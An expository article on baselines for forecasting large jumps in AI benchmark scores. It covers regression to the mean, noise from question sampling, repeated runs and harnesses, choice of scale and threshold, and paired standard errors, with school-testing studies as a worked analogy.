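# Regression to the mean and baselines for forecasting large jumps in AI benchmark performance

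## How noise produces large improvements

Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. It occurs wherever chance affects measurements, such as school test scores, sports results, and the scores of AI systems on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare systems.

Forecasters of AI progress encounter regression to the mean because benchmark scores sometimes rise sharply. When a new system scores 20 points above the last one, people ask what caused the increase and whether another will follow. Before answering either question, a forecaster needs a baseline, which is the probability of a jump given only the distribution of past changes. A jump is a change above a threshold the forecaster sets in advance, on a stated scale and over a stated time step.

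Scores sometimes jump when nothing has improved, so a baseline has to account for noise first. Schools are a good first example because many of them give the same test every year, most change slowly, and economists have measured how much of the movement in their scores lasts.

### True scores, noise and reliability

Suppose that a school, a pupil or an AI system could take a test endlessly often, with fresh questions and fresh runs each time. Its average over all those repetitions is its true score. Any single test gives a somewhat different number, and the difference is measurement noise:

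measured score = true score + noise

For a school, noise comes from which children happen to be in the year group, from a flu season, or from questions that happen to match what a teacher covered. For an AI system it comes from the choice of questions and from answers that vary between runs. The usual assumptions are that noise averages zero and has no connection with the true score. The variance of the measured scores (the average squared distance from their mean, whose square root is the standard deviation, or SD) is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the noise. Reliability is the share of that total that comes from differences in true scores:

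reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + noise variance)

At a reliability of zero, scores are pure luck. Lane, in *Regression Toward the Mean*, simulates 25 people who each guess the outcome of 12 coin flips. One of them gets 10 right, and the best forecast of that person's next result is still 6, the same as for everyone else. Most tests mix luck with ability, and for them the best forecast lies somewhere between the score and the average. Truman Kelley wrote down the rule for educational tests in 1927, and Wainer (2000), in *Kelley's Paradox*, restates it:

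estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (measured score − group mean)

According to OnlineStatBook, a free statistics textbook, a test's reliability depends on the population taking it, since the same exam with the same noise separates very different schools well and nearly identical schools badly. The formula also assumes that the average true score rises in a straight line with the measured score. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, warns that this assumption looks harmless but conflicts with some traditional results of test theory. The line is exactly straight when true scores and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

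Few people allow for regression to the mean unprompted. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 108 graduate students that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that the score was a true score plus random error. They then asked the students for a range for the true score. Since 140 is far above the average of 100, the error was more likely positive than negative, and the range should have extended further below 140 than above it. Only 24 students gave such a range, while 73 centred theirs on 140 and 11 extended theirs further above it.

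Francis Galton described regression to the mean in 1886, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. He compared 930 adult children with their 205 pairs of parents and found that the children deviated from the average height, 68¼ inches, by only two-thirds as much as their parents did. In the same table, the parents of unusually tall or short men deviated only one-third as much as the men did. The pattern appears in both directions because it follows from any imperfect correlation, not from a force that pulls each new generation towards the average.

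### From scores to changes

A change is the difference between two successive measurements, and each of the two carries its own noise. Subtracting one from the other removes a true score that has stayed put. It does not remove the noise, because bad luck in one year and good luck in the next combine into a large rise. When the two years' noise is independent, the variances add. In a stable population, where no true score moves at all,

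variance of the change = 2N

where N is the variance of the noise in a single measurement. If true scores also move, by amounts that vary from school to school with variance T and have nothing to do with the noise, then

variance of the change = T + 2N

Changes are therefore much harder to measure than levels. Subtracting one year's scores from another's removes the lasting differences between schools, which make up most of the signal in a single year's scores, and doubles the noise variance.

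The frequency of large changes follows if the changes have a normal distribution. Write g for the average change and c for the threshold:

P(change ≥ c) = 1 − Φ((c − g) / √(T + 2N))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of SDs.

### A state where no school improves

In an imaginary state, schools have a mean score of 50. Their true scores have an SD of 8, and the noise has an SD of 6. The variances, 64 and 36, sum to 100, so measured scores have an SD of 10 and a reliability of 64/100, or 0.64.

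If no school's true score changes over a year, g and T are both zero. The change in measured scores then has a variance of 2 × 36 = 72 and an SD of 8.49. A gain of 10 points is 10/8.49 = 1.18 SDs, and 11.9% of a bell curve lies above that point. About that share of schools will therefore gain 10 points or more, and as many will lose 10 or more. In a state with 1,000 schools, noise alone would produce roughly 119 large improvements, the biggest typically about 27 points.

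The probability of a 10-point gain changes once the forecaster knows a school's starting score. By Kelley's formula, schools that scored 30 have an average true score of 50 + 0.64 × (30 − 50) = 37.2, so their expected score next year is 37.2 and their expected gain is 7.2 points. To gain 10, they must reach 40, which is 2.8 points more than expected. Uncertainty about the true score contributes a variance of 64 × (1 − 0.64) = 23, and next year's noise contributes 36. The total variance is 59, which gives an SD of 7.68. The 2.8-point gap is 0.36 SDs, so about 36% of these schools gain at least 10 points.

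*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives a general formula for forecasts that produces the same SD. If a predictor has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, knowing its value multiplies the SD of possible outcomes by √(1 − ρ²). In the stable state, one year's scores have a correlation of 0.64 with the next year's, so the SD falls from 10 to 10 × √(1 − 0.64²) = 7.68. Even a correlation of 0.40, in the paper's example, narrows the range by only 8%.

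| Score in the first year | Expected change | Chance of gaining 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +7.2 | 36% |
| 40 | +3.6 | 20% |
| 50 | 0 | 10% |
| 60 | −3.6 | 4% |
| 70 | −7.2 | 1% |

If the state sent advisers to every school that scored 30, over a third of those schools would make a double-digit gain the following year even if the advisers did nothing. Lane describes a similar problem in a trial that gave the drug propranolol to 25 pupils whose scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were lower than their other results suggested. On a retest they gained 120 points on average, compared with the usual 38 on a second attempt. The drug may have caused some of that gain. But the researchers had chosen pupils who were likely to have been unlucky the first time, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the drug's effect from regression to the mean.

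Real change adds little to the number of schools that gain 10 points or more. If the schools' true scores also move, some up and some down, with an SD of 5 points a year, then T is 25 and the variance of the measured change is 25 + 72 = 97. The share of schools that gain 10 or more rises from 12% to between 15% and 16%. Noise still accounts for 72/97, or 74%, of the variance in changes.

### How much of a school's gain lasts

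When Massachusetts released its test scores in November 1999, the Provincetown district had improved more than any other. The *Boston Globe* interviewed the high school principal and several teachers for a long article about changes in the school's teaching. Only 26 pupils at the school took the tenth-grade test. *Volatility in School Test Scores* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) uses this example to introduce a study of how often such gains are meaningful.

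The two economists used the reading and maths scores of nearly 300,000 North Carolina pupils in grades three to five, from 1992–93 to 1998–99. They modelled each school's average as the sum of a permanent part, a part that carries over from year to year with a new shift each year, and a part that lasts only one year. In their model, the variance of a change in a school's average is again T + 2N, where T is the variance of the lasting shifts and N is the variance of the one-year part.

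They could calculate some of the noise directly. Each year's fourth grade is a new sample of children, and the variance of a sample average is the variance among the children divided by their number. The variance in maths scores within the average school was 0.87, on a scale where the variance among all pupils is 1. Dividing by 68, the average number of pupils per grade in American elementary schools, gives 0.013. Schools differ so little from one another that even this small variance gave a school of this size a margin of error running from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools. They inferred the rest of the temporary variation, from causes such as barking dogs and disruptive pupils, from how much of one year's gain schools lost the next year.

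| North Carolina schools, fourth grade | Average number of pupils | Share of the variance in scores that does not last | Share of the variance in annual changes that does not last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 28 | 20% | 79% |
| Middle fifth | 56 | 14% | 73% |
| Largest fifth | 104 | 9% | 73% |

The test therefore measured a school's level well but its improvement poorly. In a companion paper, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger estimated that temporary factors accounted for 74% of the variance in changes in fourth-grade maths scores alone, which happens to match the figure for the imaginary state with 5-point shifts. In California, the share was 86% among the smallest schools and 72% among the largest.

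North Carolina honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most. Over four years, more than a quarter of the smallest tenth of elementary schools were honoured at least once, compared with about 1% of the largest tenth, although average gains in the two groups did not differ significantly. Small schools were also overrepresented among those with extremely low scores. Education Week (2001) quoted Kane as saying that such schemes were "picking out lucky and unlucky schools".

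The non-persistent share includes slightly more than measurement noise. A disruptive pupil may really set a class back for a year, and Kane and Staiger count that as non-persistent too. The difference hardly matters to a forecaster, since neither effect lasts into the next year. However, their percentages describe schools. AI systems improve far faster than schools do, which makes the persistent part of each change larger, so anyone who wants the equivalent figure for a benchmark has to estimate it separately.

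### What "the mean" is when scores rise

In the imaginary state, the mean was fixed at 50. AI scores rise over time, so the mean is the trend, or the usual pace of gain if the forecaster is working with changes. Regression to the mean therefore does not imply that next year's systems will fall back to the average of all earlier systems.

Suppose that scores on a benchmark have risen by 10 points a year, so that the trend stands at 50 this year and 60 next year. A new system scores 60 now. Its trend residual, the distance between its score and the line fitted to earlier scores, is +10. If 64% of such a residual usually carries over, the expected score next year is 60 + 6.4 = 66.4. That is a gain of 6.4 points where the usual gain is 10. In general

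expected gain = usual gain − (share of the residual that fades × residual)

and the expected gain turns negative only when the second term outgrows the first. If the usual gain were 1 point a year, the same system's lead would give 1 − 3.6, an expected fall of 2.6 points.

Kahneman and Tversky described an example of slow improvement from a flight school, where instructors had noticed that cadets they praised for an excellent manoeuvre usually did worse on the next one. The instructors concluded that praise does harm. Kahneman and Tversky explained that the cadets did worse because performance is not perfectly reliable and "progress between successive maneuvers is slow". If the cadets had been improving quickly, an excellent manoeuvre would have been followed by a smaller improvement than usual, and the instructors might have noticed nothing.

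A score can fall without any decline in ability. If a developer tests the same system twice and gets a lower score the second time, the difference is due to luck. A record, meaning the best score published on a benchmark up to a given date, cannot fall, so regression to the mean appears only as a pause or a run of small gains after a large one.

A rising trend also makes large gains more common. If every school in the imaginary state truly improved by 4 points, a gain of 10 would need only 6 points of luck, or 0.71 SDs. The share of schools gaining at least 10 points would rise from 12% to 24%, even though no school truly improved faster than any other. A large gain is evidence of something unusual only to the extent that it exceeds what the ordinary trend and noise would produce together.

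This assumes that the pace of improvement has not changed. If it has, the old trend line is the wrong mean, and forecasts that regress towards it will be wrong in the same direction year after year.

### Why a forecaster starts from a baseline

A forecaster who looks at a reported jump usually knows who built the system, what they changed, and how they explain the result. Kahneman and Tversky call such evidence about the particular case singular information, and they call knowledge of how similar cases have turned out distributional information. They thought neglecting distributional information was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. Their familiar example is the writer or scientist who has missed every past deadline and still plans the next project as if nothing will go wrong.

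Their earlier experiments suggest that people can ignore a base rate even when the description they are given is uninformative. They told one group that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and gave another group the reverse numbers. Both groups read a sketch of Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability, well liked by his colleagues. The sketch contained nothing relevant to engineering or law, yet the median answer in both groups was a 50% chance that he was an engineer. When later asked about a person picked at random, with no description, the groups used the base rates and answered 30% and 70%. Much of the information that accompanies a new benchmark record may also be fluent and specific but no help in telling a lasting gain from a lucky one.

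Their remedy is to pull an intuitive estimate towards the average of similar cases, and to pull it further when such estimates have been less accurate in the past. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of outcomes in it (adjusted for any long-term trend), makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher believes it can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. This is Kelley's formula with predictive accuracy in place of reliability.

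The procedure has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had evaluated it systematically, and Hogarth and Soyer (2021), in *Regression to the Mean*, still found a lack of systematic experiments on whether people overlook regression. The arithmetic does not depend on such experiments, because regression follows from the noise and the spread of true scores whether or not people notice it.

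A more serious objection for anyone forecasting jumps is that corrected forecasts stay near the average and so almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but reply that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. For large jumps, it is better to forecast a probability as well as a single best guess. The schools that scored 30 have an expected gain of 7.2 points, so a forecaster who gives only a best guess will never predict a 10-point jump for any of them, even though more than a third will make one.

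## Defining the jump: scale, time step and threshold

How often AI scores jump depends on the scale, time step and threshold that the forecaster chooses. The same benchmark history can contain many jumps under one set of choices and none under another.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, so the simplest measure of a gain is percentage points, which anyone can check against a published table. However, the same gain can mean something very different near the bottom of the scale than in the middle. A system that rises 9 points from 1% to 10% solves ten times as many problems as before, while one that rises 9 points from 50% to 59% solves only 18% more.

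Log-odds distinguish these two gains. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

| Rise | Gain in points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9 | −4.60 | −2.20 | 2.40 |
| 50% to 59% | 9 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In log-odds, the first gain is 2.40, nearly seven times the second. A rise from 90% to 99% is also a gain of 2.40, because it cuts failures from ten in a hundred to one.

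Stretching the ends of the scale partly corrects for floor and ceiling effects, which occur when a test is too hard or too easy to separate the systems taking it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard maths benchmark, although the second was much more capable. Progress at the floor is invisible until systems begin to solve the easiest questions, and then it can look sudden. At the ceiling, large improvements in capability barely raise the score.

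A benchmark's floor can be above 0% and its ceiling below 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can make a perfect score impossible. The forecaster should first rescale each score to its position between the real floor and ceiling. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 40% then becomes a rise from 6.7% to 20%, and the gain in log-odds increases from 0.44 to 1.25.

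Log-odds also magnify the effect of luck near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, one extra correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.70 at a score of 1% but by only 0.04 at a score of 50%. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by counting only gains that start and finish between, say, 5% and 95%.

### One scale for many benchmarks

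Log-odds put a single benchmark on a better scale, but they cannot show whether 40% on one test is more impressive than 70% on another, and they cannot extend a series after systems have reached the ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into one score per model.

The method comes from item response theory, a branch of test theory that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

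score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

log-odds of the score = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

so one extra unit of capability adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. In points, the gain varies. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, four equal steps in capability take a model from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%.

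How steeply scores rise with capability depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive to capability within a narrow range. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range, but there are few at each level, so the results are noisier. Scores on a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty can therefore rise sharply while capability rises at its usual pace.

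Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark, by finding the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Few models had been tested on every benchmark, but models tested on several linked those benchmarks together. If a model scores 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is probably harder, and the method can use that difference to compare models tested on only one of the two.

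The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the researchers fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The published index instead fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It now draws on 41 benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

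The index also reduces each model to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A large gain in coding alone may barely move the ECI, so the index is a good choice for questions about general capability but a poor one for questions about a particular skill.

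### Time horizon as a scale

The research organisation METR measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. For Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a system's 50% time horizon is the time that skilled people need for tasks the system completes half the time. They gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed people on most of them, and had AI systems attempt them repeatedly. They then fitted

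probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same formula as the ECI's, except that human working time sets the difficulty of each task in advance.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings. In minutes, the last doubling accounts for half of the gain, so each new doubling would be a bigger jump than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is the same size. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend on that scale and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses the logarithm, because it makes progress roughly linear.

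The logarithm of the time horizon also tracks the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that one explained 85% of the variance in the other, and when Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. A forecaster can use whichever measure suits the question. Time horizon has the more intuitive unit, but it also has a ceiling. The longest tasks in the original set took people about 30 hours, and estimates near that length are based on few tasks.

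### When steady progress looks like a leap

The scoring rule can create a jump by itself. Suppose a task has ten steps, the system succeeds or fails at each independently, and it gets credit only if all ten are right. Its chance of getting credit is then its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Score on whole tasks | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
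| 50% | 0.1% | | |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 24.1 | 1.5 |

Accuracy per step rises by 10 points each time. The whole-task scores alone would look like years of failure followed by a 24-point jump. In log-odds, the last gain in the whole-task score is slightly smaller than the first.

Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones suddenly show it. For *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind review, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for dramatic cases. They found that on most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points, and that performance almost never went from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling up. The few exceptions include GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight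 Neglect, a task from a contest for problems that larger models get wrong. Both jumps came with roughly ten times as much training computation, or more.

Shah and colleagues suggest that measurement explains many of the smaller cases. Some studies tested only about five models across a very wide range of computation, which can make a smooth curve look like a step. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that most apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. Measures that gave partial credit produced smoother trends.

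The review supports a low estimate for extreme jumps but gives no baseline, because it searched for striking examples without counting how many tasks and model generations could have produced one. Even on broad benchmarks, where the review describes progress as predictable, forecasts across a tenfold increase in computation missed by up to 20 points, which many people would call a jump. Shah and colleagues also concede that partial credit may be the wrong measure when only a finished task is useful. A program that almost works may be useless to its user, so a forecaster who cares about working programs should keep the all-or-nothing score and expect it to change suddenly.

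### Per year, per record or per release

Shah and colleagues measured progress against computation and research effort, and explicitly made no claim about its speed in calendar time. A forecaster estimating the probability of a jump next year needs a time step in calendar time.

Changes per release are the hardest to interpret because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano came out on the same day with ECI scores of 150 and 141, and this 9-point drop does not measure progress. Per-release changes are informative only within a consistent product line, such as one company's flagship models.

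Changes per record avoid this problem and provide more observations than annual changes, but their size depends on how often records are set. The best ECI score among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, one new record a year would bring a gain of 14 points, while one a month would bring gains of about 1.2. With a threshold of 5 points, every yearly record would count as a jump and no monthly record would, although progress would be equally fast. Developers can also shift the count by holding a model back or releasing it in stages. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, beat GPT-5's record by only 0.3 points.

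Shorter steps also contain less real progress but no less noise, so noise makes up a larger share of the variance.

Annual changes are easier to compare across benchmarks and fit the way people plan, but a benchmark that lasts three years yields only three of them. Measuring the gain from January to January, then from February to February, and so on gives more windows, but they overlap. Two years of monthly gains contain 13 such windows, and neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 months. A single large gain in the twelfth month would appear in 12 of the 13, so a forecaster who treated each window as a separate observation would count one jump 12 times. Overlapping windows are fine for drawing a graph, but only the first and last, which do not overlap, can count as separate observations.

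A probability per record also differs from a probability per year. If each record independently has a 5% chance of being a jump and seven records appear in a year, the chance of at least one jump that year is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

### One gain, four thresholds

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro raised the ECI record from 158.55 to 161.71. The previous record holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, had been released 49 days earlier. A line fitted to the 11 earlier records of reasoning models, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026, rises by 13.4 points a year and predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro's release date. The gain can be expressed in four ways.

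| Type of threshold | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 161.71 − 158.55 | 3.2 points |
| Multiple of the usual gain | 3.16 / 2.19, the average of the ten earlier gains | 1.4 times |
| Trend residual in SDs | 2.33 / 1.07, the SD of the earlier residuals | 2.2 SDs |
| Months ahead of trend | 2.33 / 1.12, the trend's monthly rise | 2.1 months |

A forecaster with a threshold of 2 SDs would have counted GPT-5.5 Pro's score as a jump, but one with a threshold of 5 points, twice the usual gain or three months would not. The trend line has to be fitted without the new score, because including it pulls the line towards that score. For example, Epoch AI's line, which is fitted to all 13 records up to June 2026, puts GPT-5.5 Pro only 1.6 points, or 1.4 SDs, above trend.

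Defining a jump by points gained makes it easiest to verify and requires no agreed trend, but ignores how long the gain took. Defining it as a multiple of the usual gain allows comparison between benchmarks with different units, but a few records that barely beat the previous ones can lower the average enough to make an ordinary gain look enormous.

The trend residual accounts for elapsed time and the normal scatter of scores, so it is the best measure for judging whether a result is unusual. It requires enough earlier records to estimate both the line and the SD, and 11 is not many. Dividing the same residual by the pace of progress gives months ahead of trend. This unit is easy to understand, and the research group AI Impacts uses a similar one, years of earlier progress, to measure historical leaps in technology. However, on a benchmark where scores have barely moved, gaining a point or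 two by luck can put a result years ahead of trend.

### Fixing the terms in advance

GPT-5.5 Pro's result shows why the forecaster must choose the threshold before seeing the score. The result counts as a jump on the residual test but not on the other three, so a forecaster who chose afterwards could get either answer. If four independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 19%. These four overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. Setting the threshold just below a gain that has already happened is worse. The largest gain in any series has no precedent at its own size, so the record will always seem to show that such jumps never happen.

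The wording of the question needs the same care. Scores depend on the harness, the software that gives a system its instructions and tools, and on how much computation the system may use for each answer. A question about a single benchmark should name the exact version and harness. For the ECI, Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score as new results arrive, so both scores in a comparison must come from the same edition. It may also change its reference points, which would alter the size of a point. The following question covers these cases, with a threshold equal to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index began:

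> Will any AI model released between 1 January and 31 December 2027 have a general ECI score at least 5.0 points above the highest score of any model released on an earlier date? All scores and release dates come from Epoch AI's public ECI data file as available at 12:00 UTC on 1 March 2028 or, if the file is unavailable then, from the last edition published before that time. If Epoch AI publishes no edition between 1 January and 1 March 2028, the question is void. Results from any harness count if Epoch AI included them in the general ECI, but scores from single-domain indices do not. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. If Epoch AI has changed the scale, a linear conversion restores these two values before the comparison. Neither the scores nor the difference is rounded.

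## Measuring the noise in scores and records

A 5-point gain may pass the forecaster's threshold even if the new system is no better, because the old and new scores both contain noise. Researchers have measured that noise most thoroughly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require a system to fix problems in real software.

### The choice of questions

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score (the SD it would have over fresh sets of questions) is

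SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from 75.4% to 82.6%. On a test of 50 tasks, the same score would have a standard error of 5.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A system that misreads the passage gets several questions wrong at once, so the test provides less information than its length suggests. On DROP, a reading test, accounting for these groups of related questions tripled the standard error.

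The formula is also unreliable on very small tests. If a system gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system's true score were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of error bar for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Repeated runs

AI systems often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The variance of a score therefore has two parts:

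variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question) / n

In one of Miller's examples, a system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two-thirds of the variance in its score then comes from differences between repeated answers to the same question. Averaging four runs of the test halves the total variance, but more runs cannot remove the third of the original variance that comes from the choice of questions.

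Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of several set-ups. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best of ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and setting it to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs at zero temperature began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged. The model searched a single file in one run and put its fix in the wrong place, but in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

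The variation between runs understates the total noise because every run uses the same tasks. One of the three models, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for that score, so variation between runs accounts for only about a quarter of the variance.

Newer models differ widely in how consistent their scores are. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building and changing web applications, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.4 points for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 2.5 points for its Opus 4.8.

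### Prompts, harnesses and computing resources

Testers also choose how to ask the questions. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

The harness can matter much more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in one harness and 76.4% in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

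Such comparisons often rely on one run per harness, and a poor connection between harness and benchmark can distort them. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. To separate harness effects from luck, they ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun. On 445 other tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

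They also found exceptions. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model but led one of them by 14 points with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern on different coding tasks, where changing the harness barely affected two models' scores but shifted a third's by 5.8 to 7.5 points. A forecaster therefore cannot apply a standard correction for each harness and has to compare systems tested in the same one.

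The advantage of an elaborate harness may also shrink as models improve. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the OpenHands harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

Anthropic found that, even with the same harness, a Claude model solved more Terminal-Bench tasks when the test computers had spare resources, mainly because fewer attempts crashed. A tester's error bars may not account for any of these choices. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

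When a benchmark's set-up changes, comparing scores from before and after can make the change look like a jump in capability. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Epoch retested key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

### Bias that does not average out

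Random noise raises a score as often as it lowers it, and it shrinks with more questions and more runs. Bias shifts a score in one direction, and repeating the test does not remove it.

Faulty questions are one source of noise in benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid. A faulty test that rejects correct solutions lowers the maximum score for every system, so most of the effect cancels when a forecaster subtracts one score from another.

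Contamination, the leak of test questions or answers into a model's training data, is harder to handle because it affects some models more than others. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that all the models it examined had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems and solutions. Models that had been trained on a problem were more likely to pass its tests, which sometimes check for details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting its models' scores on it.

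Developers can also tune a system to a public test by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Gains from contamination and tuning both persist when the same test is rerun, so they can look like lasting progress until someone tests the system on new questions.

### Why two models share part of their error

Two systems that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions. If the sample happens to be easy, both scores are too high, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that error. Miller gives the formula for the standard error of the difference between models A and B:

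SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions. If the models had taken separate tests, r would be zero, and two scores with standard errors of 1.8 points each would differ with a standard error of 2.5 points. With r at 0.5 on the same test, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar ability is about the same as that of one model's score, so outsiders can estimate the noise in a comparison even when a leaderboard publishes only total scores.

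With results for each task, a forecaster can calculate the paired standard error directly. Tasks that both systems solve, or that both fail, contribute nothing to the difference. If b is the number that only the new system solves and c the number that only the old one solves, then

change = (b − c)/n

SE of the change = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the score on a 500-task benchmark rises from 78.4% to 79.2%, or from 392 solved tasks to 396. If the new system solves 35 tasks that the old one fails, and the old one solves 31 that the new one fails, the gain is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.6. The 95% interval runs from −2.4 to +4.0 points, so the new system may well be worse.

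The shared error also reduces the noise variance of a change in score, from 2N to 2N(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

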